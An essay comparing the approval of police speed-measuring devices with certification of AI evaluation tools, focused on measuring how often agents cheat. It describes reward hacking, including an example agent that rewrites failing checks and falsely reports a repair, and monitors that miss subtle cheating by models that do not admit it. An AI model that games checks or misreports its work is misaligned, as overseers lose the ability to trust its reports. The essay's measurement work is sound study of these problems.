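# Approving AI evaluation tools the way police speed-measuring devices are approved: tolerances, test conditions and a conforming products list

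## Background: speed-device approval and AI evaluation tools

In type approval, a laboratory tests a sample of one model of measuring instrument against a published specification, and an authority approves the whole model if the sample passes. From the 1980s, the United States ran a voluntary type-approval scheme for the radar (radio wave) and lidar (laser pulse) devices that police use to measure traffic speed. Models that passed went on a Conforming Product List (CPL), kept by or for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

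An AI evaluation tool is a package of software and procedure that produces a result about an AI model, such as how often it cheats at its tasks. People who never saw the test may rely on that result as evidence, much as a traffic court relies on a radar reading. A body that wanted to certify such tools in advance would have to settle the same questions as the speed-device scheme, including how much error to allow, what to check the readings against and how a change to the product affects its approval. The comparison is limited because a model's behaviour has no physical unit, as speed does, and can change with every update.

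### How radar measures speed

Police radar depends on the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of a wave when its source and receiver move towards or away from each other. *Police Traffic Radar* (1980), by the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission, gives the example of a locomotive horn, which sounds higher as the train approaches and lower once it has passed. A radar unit transmits a steady beam of microwaves at a known frequency, and a vehicle in the beam reflects some of it back. If the vehicle is approaching, the returning wave has a slightly higher frequency than the outgoing one. The difference is proportional to the vehicle's speed, so the unit measures it and converts it into miles per hour. For a car approaching at 35 mph and a beam of about 10.5 billion cycles per second, the shift is roughly 1,100 cycles per second. The conversion comes from physics, so anyone who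 knows the transmitted frequency can calculate the shift for any speed.

That is the stationary case, with the patrol car parked. In moving mode, the unit measures the patrol car's own speed from reflections off the ground and the closing speed from the reflection off an oncoming vehicle, then subtracts the first from the second. Any error in the patrol speed therefore causes an error of the same size in the reading for the other vehicle.

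In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with a reference of known value. The fuller definition in the *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology* (2022), the glossary of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), adds a second step, which is to use that comparison to turn later readings into results. Calibration establishes how far off an instrument is, and adjustment then corrects it. The American radar specifications use "tolerance" for the largest error that a specification allows, though OIML prefers "maximum permissible error".

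Traceability matters because a reference is only as reliable as whatever it was checked against. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the international definition, under which a result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. For radar, the chain might start with an officer's tuning fork, whose vibration imitates the Doppler shift from a car at a stated speed, and run through a laboratory's frequency counter to a national frequency standard.

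### From a police resolution to a courtroom in Miami

In 1976 the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) passed a resolution seeking NHTSA's support for health, safety and performance standards for speed-measuring devices, and for "testing of the devices, and publication of tests results". According to NHTSA's *Model Performance Specifications for Police Traffic Radar Devices* (1982), police departments had no nationally recognised performance standard to consult when they bought radar, and operator training, usually arranged with the manufacturer's help, lasted from less than an hour to several days. Many officers came away believing that the devices were infallible.

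NHTSA responded in August 1977 with an agreement for the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that later became NIST, to write performance standards. The period's best-known court ruling came almost two years later, so the scheme did not begin as a reaction to it.

The ruling came from an evidentiary hearing in Dade County, Florida, in April 1979. Judge Alfred Nesbitt heard nine days of testimony on whether the radar devices of the time were reliable enough to serve as evidence and whether officers were adequately trained to use them. The order, in a group of cases headed *State of Florida v. Aquilera*, appears in full in the report of the North Carolina Legislative Research Commission. According to the order, the hearing produced more than two thousand pages of testimony and argument and thirty-three exhibits. Nobody disputed the Doppler principle. The argument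 was about what could make the displayed speed wrong: reflections from another vehicle, interference from citizens' band (CB) radios or the patrol car's heater fan, a poorly mounted unit, and a feature that automatically locked the display on a speed above a preset threshold.

The State's witnesses denied that these were real problems, but their denial relied on trained officers recognising false readings and not writing tickets for them. Dr Nichols, a defence expert, prescribed an intensive course with written examinations, and Nesbitt understood him to imply that even this would only reduce the errors. On 7 May 1979 Nesbitt held that the reliability of the devices, as police were then using them, "has not been established beyond and to the exclusion of every reasonable doubt", and he suppressed the readings.

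Two other passages of the order bear on certification. Nesbitt asked how much of the millions of dollars in speeding fines had come from people the courts had wrongly convicted, some of whom would also have paid higher insurance premiums or lost their licences. He also partly blamed purchasing, because he thought manufacturers could build better devices but knew that government buyers put economy ahead of quality. He proposed that a state purchasing office hire independent radar engineers to set high specifications. NHTSA and the Bureau were already drafting something similar.

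Later decisions in New Jersey and Hawaii generally upheld police radar, and its predicted nationwide collapse did not happen. But NHTSA asked the Bureau to test the six models at issue in Miami.

### What the Bureau found

NHTSA published the results in February 1980 in *Police Traffic Radar*. The Bureau's engineers had tested seven units of the six models, first in the laboratory and then on the road, with a compact car, a two-door sedan and a motor home as targets. Trucks made a meaningful difference to the readings, but heat, high-tension power lines and aiming the antenna backwards while watching the display in a mirror did not.

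In moving mode, a unit could measure the patrol car's speed against a slower truck ahead instead of the ground, and so display too low a speed for the patrol car. It then subtracted too little from the closing speed, which made the oncoming vehicle appear faster than it was. Engineers called this shadowing and saw it in every unit but one. In one case, large trucks passed a patrol car going 50 mph, and the unit showed 17 mph for the patrol car and 74 mph for the target. Those readings add up to a closing speed of 91 mph, so if the closing speed was correct, the oncoming vehicle was going about 41 mph.

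The engineers also found that sweeping the antenna of a two-piece unit across its own display console always produced a false reading, in one case 101 mph. Heater and air-conditioner fans registered as traffic on four units, but only when no real target was present. A CB radio in the same car disturbed all but one of the units tested with it. A powerful police radio in the car often made the display go blank, but the Bureau did not count this as an error because a blank display gives the officer no false number to use. The 1982 specifications likewise define an erroneous reading as a displayed speed that is outside the tolerance or does not come from a target vehicle, which excludes a blank display.

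NHTSA concluded from the tests that the six devices gave reliable and accurate measurements, although an inattentive or untrained operator might get a wrong reading or attribute a correct one to the wrong vehicle. The Bureau was more cautious in its own report. It declined to generalise to any manufacturer's product line because it had tested only one or two units of each model. It also thought that skilled operators could avoid the errors, but it had not studied how far they could.

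The second of these gaps seems more serious. Much of the dispute in Miami was about whether training would catch the errors, and the tests did not answer that question. Type approval cannot avoid the first gap, because it judges a whole model from a sample. By 2016 the American scheme required a manufacturer to submit exactly one production unit. This gap probably matters less for an AI evaluation tool, because copies of a program do not vary as manufactured radar units do, provided that everyone runs the same version with the same settings.

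### The rule that NHTSA dropped

NHTSA had intended to do more than give advice. Its 1980 paper announced a "qualified products list" of the models that police could buy with federal highway safety money. The list would appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On 8 January 1981 the agency published the Bureau's draft as a proposed federal rule.

NHTSA received nineteen comments, including nine from state or local police and traffic safety departments and three from manufacturers. The draft required a stationary unit to correctly measure the speed of a vehicle at 500 feet. NHTSA deleted this requirement after several commenters objected that nobody could repeat the test, because the draft did not describe the target vehicle or the surroundings closely enough. Three commenters feared that a new standard would set off court challenges to every device already in use.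 The agency answered that courts should not treat the specifications as a judgement on existing units, which it still considered reliable when officers installed and used them properly. Anyone who certified AI evaluation tools would face the same problem, since results from uncertified tools are already in circulation.

The agency then abandoned the rule, saying its benefits "can be achieved without the issuance of a Federal regulation". In March 1982 it published the technical content as model specifications, which states and localities were free to adopt. Besides setting accuracy requirements, the specifications banned the automatic lock because it kept officers from following a vehicle for a while before they trusted the number. The Bureau had recorded no false readings from the lock, but NHTSA called the ban one of the most significant features of the document.

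The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) eventually regained its programme. NHTSA authorised the IACP to adopt the specifications, and planned tests that the association would help oversee and report. Police Chief Magazine's *Speed-Measuring Devices* (2009) describes the IACP running voluntary tests and publishing the conforming products list under an agreement with NHTSA. The IACP gave up its oversight of testing on 1 October 2015, and NHTSA managed the programme itself from then on.

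### What the list was

No federal rule required manufacturers to submit devices. Under NHTSA's *Interim Administrative Guide for the Traffic Enforcement Technologies Program* (2016), police were "strongly encouraged (but not required)" to use listed devices, regardless of how the purchase was funded. The list mattered in practice because of a grant condition. NHTSA's *Conforming Product List* (15 September 2025) defines the listed devices as those eligible for purchase with federal highway safety grants, and adds that the test results are not an endorsement.

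A device's place on the list had no evidential force of its own, and its weight in court depended on state law. NHTSA set up the scheme largely so that courts would trust radar, but the means it had was a condition on spending. NHTSA's *Speed Measuring Device Conformity* (2024), a notice of 21 November 2024, announced that the agency would retire the list a year later in favour of an industry-based verification programme.

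### The parts of an AI evaluation tool

An evaluation tool measures the behaviour of an AI model, called the target model, and has four parts. The test tasks are the situations in which the tool places the target model, with their instructions and materials. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and limits, and records what it does. The grader decides whether a recorded run shows the behaviour being measured, and may be a person, a program or another AI model. The method of analysis turns the grader's decisions into a reported figure.

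As a running example, suppose a tool reports how often an AI agent cheats. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, running programs and editing files. In one task, the agent receives a small faulty program and a set of automatic checks that fail because of the fault. Its instructions are to repair the program and leave the checks alone. The harness copies the files into an isolated environment, gives the agent a command line and one hour, and logs every command. After forty minutes without success, the agent rewrites the checks so that they always pass and reports that it has repaired the program. The grader reads the log, applies a written rule about what counts as cheating, and marks the run as a cheat.

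The harness repeats this across other tasks until it has, say, 500 runs. If the grader marks 20 of them as cheating, the analysis reports a cheating rate of 4%. A standard 95% interval would run from about 2.6% to 6.1% if the runs were independent, but repeated runs on the same task usually resemble each other, so the interval should probably be wider. The interval also reflects only sampling error, not mistakes by the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one honest run in a hundred would produce about five of those 20 marks.

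The measurand is the quantity a measurement is meant to determine. For radar, it is the speed of one vehicle at one moment, and the vehicle has that speed whether or not a patrol car is nearby. For the example tool's 4%, it is the agent's rate of cheating under a stated set of tasks, harness, time limit and rule about what counts as cheating. If the time limit were half an hour instead of an hour, the rate might be quite different, and neither result would be a mistake.

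Developers use results of this kind to decide whether a model is ready for release, and customers use them to choose between models. Outside assessors and public authorities may have to judge a model on runs they did not watch. A harness that fails to log some of the agent's commands can make a dishonest agent look honest, and an overly strict grader can fail a sound agent. Unlike a driver disputing a speeding ticket, who was in the car at the time, the reader of an evaluation result often has little besides the number and a description of the method.

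Certifying an evaluation tool is separate from certifying the AI model or the people who test it. Speed enforcement has the same division. The conforming products list covered the device, while operator certification covered the officer's competence. NHTSA urged every state to set up such certification, with renewal every one to three years. Neither scheme assessed whether the speeding car was roadworthy. Similarly, an AI model can be certified and an auditor accredited without anyone having checked that the evaluation tool measures the behaviour it reports.

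## How much error a listed tool may make

To judge how wrong a radar reading is, a laboratory has to know what the unit should have displayed. The Doppler formula supplies this for any speed:

shift = 2 × speed × transmitted frequency ÷ speed of light

The formula includes a 2 because the vehicle's motion changes the frequency twice, once when the wave arrives and again when it reflects. K-band radar, one of three types that American police use, transmits at 24,050 to 24,250 megahertz (a hertz is one cycle per second, a megahertz a million). In the middle of that band, the formula gives about 72.02 hertz for each mile per hour. NHTSA's *Speed-Measuring Device Specifications* (2016), the radar specification behind the Conforming Product List, uses 72.0301, a difference of one part in ten thousand. A car approaching at 50 mph therefore shifts the frequency by about 3,602 hertz.

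The formula applies to a car heading straight for the antenna. A patrol car is usually parked beside the road, at an angle to the traffic, and its radar measures only the part of a vehicle's motion that lies along the line between the two. That part equals the vehicle's speed times the cosine of the angle. At 15 degrees the cosine is 0.966, so a car doing 50 mph produces a shift of 3,479 hertz and the unit reads about 48 mph. This cosine effect can only lower a reading when the patrol car is parked, but in moving mode it can also raise one, because the unit may measure the patrol car's own speed from objects off to the side and get too low a figure.

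### The limits for radar

NHTSA set separate tolerances for the tuning fork, for the unit's response to the fork, and for readings of real vehicles whose speed the laboratory has determined independently.

| Check | Tolerance | Acceptable results at 50 mph (K-band) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the tuning fork | ±½% | 3,584 to 3,620 hertz |
| Unit's reading of the fork | ±1 mph | 49 to 51 mph |
| Reading of a vehicle, patrol car parked | +1 or −2 mph | 48 to 51 mph |
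| Reading of a vehicle, patrol car moving | ±2 mph | 48 to 52 mph |

The fork has the tightest limit, presumably because any error in it carries over into the check on the unit. At 50 mph, the fork's limit of half a percent is a quarter of a mile per hour, which is a quarter of the unit's own allowance. The moving-mode limit is wider than the fork's and applies to the displayed speeds of both the patrol car and the target. A wider limit seems reasonable for the target's speed, since the unit calculates it by subtracting one measurement from another.

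A unit in a parked patrol car may read 2 mph low but only 1 mph high, probably because the two errors have different consequences. A unit that reads low may let off a driver who was slightly over the limit, whereas one that reads high may produce a ticket for a driver who was not speeding. The cosine effect also pulls stationary readings down, but it does not explain the wider tolerance for low readings, because NHTSA's definition of an erroneous reading already allows for the angle before comparing the reading with the tolerance. NHTSA did not favour the motorist consistently, since the tolerance for a moving patrol car is symmetrical even though the same argument applies there.

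The 2016 specification keeps the rule that a blank display is not an erroneous reading. In the low-voltage test, the laboratory gives the unit a signal from a tuning fork and lowers the supply voltage by about 0.2 volts a second, continuing past the point where a warning comes on until the unit stops producing speeds. The unit may stop calculating and go blank, but it fails if it displays an erroneous speed as the voltage falls, even with the warning on. When the voltage recovers, it must display the original speed again. NHTSA applied the same blank-display rule to the tests for electrical and radio interference.

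A unit that was always blank would pass the interference tests but fail others, because it must also respond to the tuning fork and read real vehicles at 20 to 100 mph. A unit that went blank fairly often might still pass. After NHTSA dropped the 500-foot test in 1982, the requirements set no minimum distance at which a unit must detect a vehicle.

### Sampling error in a cheating rate

No formula predicts how often an AI agent will cheat. An evaluation tool's measured cheating rate can be wrong because the tool observed a limited number of runs (sampling error) or because the grader misjudged some of them (grader error). More runs reduce sampling error but not grader error, so a specification needs a separate limit for each.

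Tools like the running example already exist. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test covers reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

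If the runs are independent, the standard error of an observed rate p from n runs is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the observed rate falls within two standard errors of the rate that an unlimited number of runs would give. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* by 茄子 (2026), gives counts of attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 11% to 17%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 60 runs, or 12.6%. The gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 2.2 points, so the ranking of those two models could easily be chance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of its runs. If it had the same number of runs, its gap from GPT-5.4 is about three standard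 errors, which is much less likely to be chance.

These calculations are probably too optimistic, because they treat runs on the same task as independent. Suppose the example tool's 500 runs are five runs on each of 100 tasks. Statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between those runs. With ρ at 0.5, the multiplier is 3, and the 500 runs carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error of a 4% cheating rate rises from 0.9 to 1.5 points.

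Gray Swan's design is also clustered. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If the interval for Opus 5.5 is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Estimating a 4% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,500 such runs.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, which proposes voluntary practices and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published through Singapore's AI safety institute, does not cover evaluations of agents and refers readers to the NIST draft, among other works. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, but lists the agent's reliability, its surrounding software and the configuration of its isolated environment as further problems.

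*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a separate NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, covers the statistics and recommends generalised linear mixed models. Such a model can give each task its own difficulty and estimate how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and how much from repeated attempts at the same task. NIST illustrated the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks measured ordinary question-answering ability, so the gain could be different for rare behaviour such as cheating.

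The NIST publication also distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. According to a summary by the research lab Future Ethics, the publication recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The distinction affects any tolerance for a cheating rate. If the tool is meant to measure the rate on exactly 25 scenarios, differences between scenarios are part of what it measures. If it is meant to measure the rate on office work in general, the choice of those 25 is a source of error, and the interval has to be wider. A tolerance of "within two percentage points" would be impossible to apply unless the specification defined which of these rates it covered.

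A certification body could test whether a tool's 95% intervals are accurate, but it should probably not require them to be a particular width. Anyone can narrow an interval by paying for more tasks, so its width reflects the evaluator's budget as much as the tool. To test accuracy, the testing laboratory would run the tool many times on a reference case (a model or recorded run whose correct result is already known) and count how often the interval contained that result. A tool whose intervals did so only 70% of the time would fail, however narrow they were.

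### Grader error

A grader can miss a run in which the agent cheated, or it can raise a false alarm over an honest one. Its sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that it marks as cheating, and its specificity is the share of honest runs that it marks as honest. The observed rate mixes correct marks with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

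Rearranging this gives a correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, an observed rate of 4.1% would imply a true rate of (0.041 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 2.4%. The sensitivity and specificity here are invented for illustration and are not estimates of Gray Swan's grading. In 1,000 runs, the agent would have cheated in about 24. The grader would have caught 21 or 22 of those and wrongly flagged 19 or 20 honest runs. Nearly half of the runs it flagged would therefore be honest, even though it judged 98% of honest runs correctly.

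At an observed rate of 0.8%, the correction gives (0.008 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or −1.4%, which is impossible. With this grader, a model that never cheated would still score about 2%, and a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs would score about 2.7%. An 80% chance of telling the two apart would require about 3,400 independent runs. An observed 0.8% therefore suggests that the real grader raised very few false alarms on that model's runs, probably not many more than one in 125.

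The following table applies the same invented grader to five of the published rates.

| Target model | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | below zero |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 69.1% |

When the true rate is below about 17%, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the tool makes the model look worse than it is. Above that rate, the tool makes the model look better than it is. This pattern is normal for a grader with a fixed sensitivity and specificity, though it would be strange in a radar unit, which would have to read slow cars as too fast and fast cars as too slow. The correction keeps the models in the same order only if the grader is equally good at judging all of them. If one model disguises its cheating well, sensitivity falls for that model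 alone, and it ranks better than it should.

The correction also requires a very precise estimate of the grader's specificity. Suppose the testing laboratory gave the grader 200 honest runs and it wrongly flagged four. The estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. With an observed rate of 4.1%, the corrected rate is 3.7% at the low end of that interval and below zero at the high end. Sensitivity matters much less when the behaviour is rare. With a 2% false-alarm rate, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

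The radar specification limits the unit's error in miles per hour and the tuning fork's error as a percentage. Neither kind of limit would work alone for a tool that measures how often a model cheats. A limit of two percentage points is strict for a model that cheats 60% of the time but useless for one that cheats 0.8% of the time, and a limit of 10% of the true rate would be impossible to meet for the second model. A workable specification might cap the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately, and require the listing to include the lowest cheating rate the tool can report. The radar specification does something roughly similar when it sets the range of speeds over which a unit must work.

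The laboratory would need many honest runs to certify a low false-alarm rate. If a grader raises no false alarms in n honest runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 honest runs with no false alarms.

### How accurate AI graders are

Few evaluators can afford to have people read every log, so they often use another AI model as the grader. The direct way to measure its accuracy is to have people label a set of runs and compare their labels with the grader's.

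Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, made this comparison for programming. They took problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and built an environment where an agent could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into its program. They detected cheating with AI judges, tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files, and compared these methods with human review and with each other. They found that the AI judge was "highly effective" in unambiguous cases and that the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

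That is encouraging, but it applies only to unambiguous cases. An agent that rewrites the checks, as in the running example, has plainly cheated, but one that exploits a flaw in the task may not have, depending on the instructions. NIST warns that evaluators increasingly need to think about such loopholes, because developers now train models by rewarding success at complex tasks, and the models may have had chances to learn exploits during that training. A specification that tested graders only on clear cases would overstate their accuracy. If people disagree about the unclear cases, the tool's tolerance cannot sensibly be tighter than the human labels support.

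UK AISI used an AI monitor to detect cheating by reading each agent's full reasoning and actions. AISI defined cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified. They describe the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

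The rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are very rare. Correcting for the errors of the invented grader above would lower the rate for GPT-5.4 from 14.1% to 13.8% and the rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 7.8% to 6.6%. The estimate of missed cases is also limited, because it comes from cheating that people managed to find. The test set would not include cheating subtle enough to escape both the people and the monitor. Asking the agent would not reliably reveal these cases either, since 茄子 reports that models did not always admit to breaking the rules when researchers asked them.

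Code that checks responses is not necessarily safer to rely on than an AI judge. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks that an AI model wrote, along with code to classify each response as successful cheating or not. Human evaluation found that 88% of the scenarios where cheating could succeed worked reliably as intended, compared with only 64% of those where it could not. These percentages describe whole scenarios, so they are not the code's sensitivity and specificity. Still, defects in more than a third of one group would be a serious problem for a tool meant to detect rates of a few percent. The study's results depend mainly on the scenarios where cheating could succeed, which had fewer defects.

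Another approach is to make cheating easier to recognise. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark plants loopholes in terminal and coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This should remove most grader error for the planted loopholes, but an agent that ignored them and cheated in some other way could go uncounted. A certification body could accept that limitation if the listing described the result as a rate of using planted loopholes rather than a rate of cheating in general.

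### Which way the tolerance should lean

The uneven tolerance for radar protects the motorist, who has no say in which device the police buy. With evaluation tools, the developer often chooses the tool that tests its own model. A false alarm delays its release or loses it a customer, while a missed case harms people who rely on the model but did not choose the tool. If the tolerance should protect whoever did not choose the instrument, in such cases it should allow more error towards overstating the cheating rate than understating it.

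When a regulator chooses the tool and uses the result to fine the developer, the situation is much closer to a speeding case, and the tolerance should instead favor the developer. But one tool may serve both purposes, and no built-in bias would suit both. It seems better to keep the grader as accurate as possible and have each party use the end of the interval that is less favorable to its claim. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That evidence would be too weak for a regulator who had to prove a rate above 5%, using the lower end, or for a developer who had to show a rate below 5%, using the upper end.

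One objection is that graders will err more in one direction whether or not anyone wants them to. A grader strict enough to catch nearly all cheating usually raises more false alarms, and UK AISI's effort to cut false alarms may have increased the number of missed cases. But false alarms are much easier to correct. If the example tool flags 20 of 500 runs, a person can read those 20 logs and remove the false alarms. Finding the missed cases means reading the other 480. If a reviewer read 100 of those at random and found no cheating, the rate among the 480 could still be as high as 3%, or about 14 missed cases, which would raise the overall rate from 4% to nearly 7%.

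For a tool whose results support a decision to release a model, a specification could therefore require a highly sensitive automatic grader and a person to confirm each case it flags. Human reviewers make mistakes too, as Efroni points out, so the laboratory should test the grader and reviewer together. Accepting the false alarms would be a poor alternative because they would give every well-behaved model a score of around 2% and hide the differences between the best models, which buyers presumably want to see.

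### When the tool has no result

An evaluation tool may fail to get an answer because the harness crashes, the log is incomplete, the grader cannot decide, or the rate is below the lowest the tool can report. The radar rule would require the tool to give no result in each case. Reporting a doubtful number with a warning would not be enough, just as a low-voltage warning does not excuse a radar device that displays a wrong speed.

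The measured cheating rate can change considerably depending on how the tool counts runs with no result. Suppose 40 of the 500 runs have incomplete logs and the grader marks 20 of the other 460 as cheating. Treating the 40 as honest gives a rate of 4.0%, and leaving them out gives 4.3%. If the agent cheated in all 40, the rate would be 12%. Leaving them out is reasonable only if the logs failed for reasons unrelated to cheating. An agent that tampers with its environment may well damage the log too, so cheating could be more common in the missing runs. The tool should report how many runs had no result and the lowest and highest cheating rates possible once they are counted. A specification should also cap the number of such runs, which the radar specification had less need to do.

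A radar device that shows no reading does the driver no harm. When a tool for testing AI models returns no result, the effect depends on the release rule. The developer can still release the model if the rule blocks release only when a test finds cheating above 5%, but not if the rule requires a test to find cheating below 5% first.

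## What the readings are checked against

A tolerance is useful only if the laboratory knows the true speed. NHTSA's 2016 radar specification gives two ways to determine it, a simulator on a bench and a timed car on a road, which use largely separate equipment.

### A simulated car and a real one

The radar unit sits on the bench facing an anechoic chamber, a box that absorbs stray reflections. The simulator receives the unit's beam, changes its frequency by an amount the engineer sets on an audio signal generator, and sends it back. For a K-band unit, a setting of 3,602 hertz should make the display show 50 mph. Raising the beam's frequency imitates an approaching car, and lowering it imitates a receding one. Three generators together can imitate a patrol speed and two target speeds.

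Some of these tests would be hard to run on a road. The engineer raises the simulated patrol speed by 3 mph per second for five seconds, and the displayed speed must track the increase. For K-band units in moving mode, the engineer also raises the closing speed from 210 to 225 mph, a range in which the unit must show no target speed.

The simulator is accurate because frequency is easy to measure. The counters on its generators must have an uncertainty below one part in a million, which at 50 mph is about 0.00005 mph. But the engineer sets the shift directly, so a unit that transmitted at the wrong frequency would still display the right speed in the simulator test and then misread real cars. A K-band unit transmitting at the top of its permitted band would read a 50 mph car about 0.2 mph too high if it converted the shift using the frequency at the middle of the band. The laboratory therefore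 measures the transmitted frequency separately, with a counter accurate to one part in ten million.

In the field test, a driver drives a car at constant speed over a measured course of at least 400 metres, on open, level ground away from other traffic. Someone times the run with a stopwatch while the radar measures the car's speed. The true speed is the distance divided by the time. The laboratory repeats this in both directions at 20, 50 and 70 mph.

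Timing the car with a stopwatch gives a much rougher reference. At 70 mph the car covers 400 metres in 12.8 seconds, so a timing error of 0.2 seconds changes the calculated speed by 1.1 mph, which is more than a stationary unit is allowed to read high. At 20 mph the same error changes it by about 0.09 mph. Averaging four runs would halve a random error, and a longer course would also help. The specification requires a stopwatch that resolves a ten-millionth of a second, which may be a misprint because nobody can press a button that precisely.

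Both references are traceable to national standards. A laboratory can calibrate its frequency counters against a national frequency standard, which is based on the second. Converting frequency to speed also requires the speed of light, which the definition of the metre has fixed since 1983. The field test needs a calibrated stopwatch and a calibrated instrument for measuring length. NHTSA's specification limits the uncertainty of the counters and seems to leave their chain of calibrations to the laboratory.

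### How good each reference is

*Calibration of Speed Enforcement Down-The-Road Radars* (Jendzurski and Paulter, NIST, 2009) compares four ways of calibrating a radar unit and gives the calculated uncertainty of a 60 mph measurement after each.

| Calibration method | Uncertainty at 68% confidence | Uncertainty at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speedometer | 3.1 mph | 6.1 mph |
| Fifth wheel | 0.68 mph | 1.4 mph |
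| Tuning fork | 0.19 mph | 0.37 mph |
| Simulator | 0.0013 mph | 0.0027 mph |

The speedometer is inaccurate mainly because it infers speed from wheel rotation, and a tyre's effective radius varies by about 5%. A fifth wheel, an extra wheel towed behind the car, rolls freely and carries a steadier load. A tuning fork's pitch depends on temperature, so an aluminium fork made for 35 mph would imitate speeds from 34.7 to 35.5 mph between 10°F and 160°F. The simulator's error comes almost entirely from its frequency source and the radar's own clock. These figures cover only calibration, not errors in use, such as attributing a reading to the wrong car.

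One of the four methods uses a fifth wheel, which technicians calibrate with a stopwatch by timing passes over a measured distance, typically half a mile. The stopwatch is not itself one of the four methods. In 1982 a commenter asked NHTSA to replace it with fifth wheels. The agency kept the stopwatch because it judged that the cost of two fifth wheels greatly outweighed the benefit.

A reference should be considerably more accurate than the instrument it checks, and metrologists often look for a factor of at least four. With a tolerance of 1 mph, the simulator far exceeds that factor, the fork falls somewhat short at 95% confidence, and the speedometer is too inaccurate to use. References for AI behaviour are often too inaccurate as well.

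The supplier of the reference also matters. NIST's *Down-the-road (DTR) radar* reports that radar manufacturers custom-build the existing simulators, which are expensive, and that NIST has designed a cheap one that laboratories can assemble from common parts. Laboratories would depend on an AI evaluation vendor in the same way if it supplied both the tool and the only cases for checking it.

### The 500-foot test

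NHTSA's 500-foot range test had no fixed reference target. Some commenters suggested defining the target vehicle by its cross section, and another wanted the exact make, model and year. NHTSA shared their concern, but in 1982 it dropped the test as unrepeatable instead of tightening it.

A truck reflects more of a radar beam than a small car, so a unit can detect it from farther away, but at 50 mph both produce the same Doppler shift. A test of speed accuracy can therefore specify the vehicle less precisely than a test of range. Even so, NHTSA said it would insist that laboratories use the same make and model for all remaining field tests.

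A body generally cannot certify a property unless it can specify a repeatable test for it. If a radar unit passes with one laboratory's truck and fails with another's hatchback, its place on the list depends as much on the choice of vehicle as on the quality of the radar. Following this rule means leaving out how far away the radar works, which police presumably care about. But even a very exact range test might not have helped them much, since the range for one 1981 sedan on one stretch of road is a poor guide to the range for other cars elsewhere.

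The same compromise arises with evaluation tools. A buyer wants to know whether a tool detects cheating in realistic office work, but two laboratories would test that with different work. Laboratories can repeat a test of whether the tool flags at least 95% of the runs in a published set in which the agent edited the checks, but passing that test establishes much less.

### Behaviour that the test helps to define

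A frequency counter and a stopwatch can check each other because a car's speed does not depend on the instrument. Cheating, however, depends on how someone defines it. In the running example, the log shows whether the agent rewrote the checks, but someone had to write the rule that counts this as cheating. A stricter rule might also count reading the checks, and the cheating rate would then rise without any change in the agent. "Dangerous capability" has the same problem, because a finding that a model can carry out a cyberattack depends on the target system, the software tools, the time allowed and the score that counts as success.

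Radar also relies on conventions, such as whether "speed" means speed along the road or towards the antenna, but a formula converts one into the other. No such formula exists for cheating rates measured under different rules.

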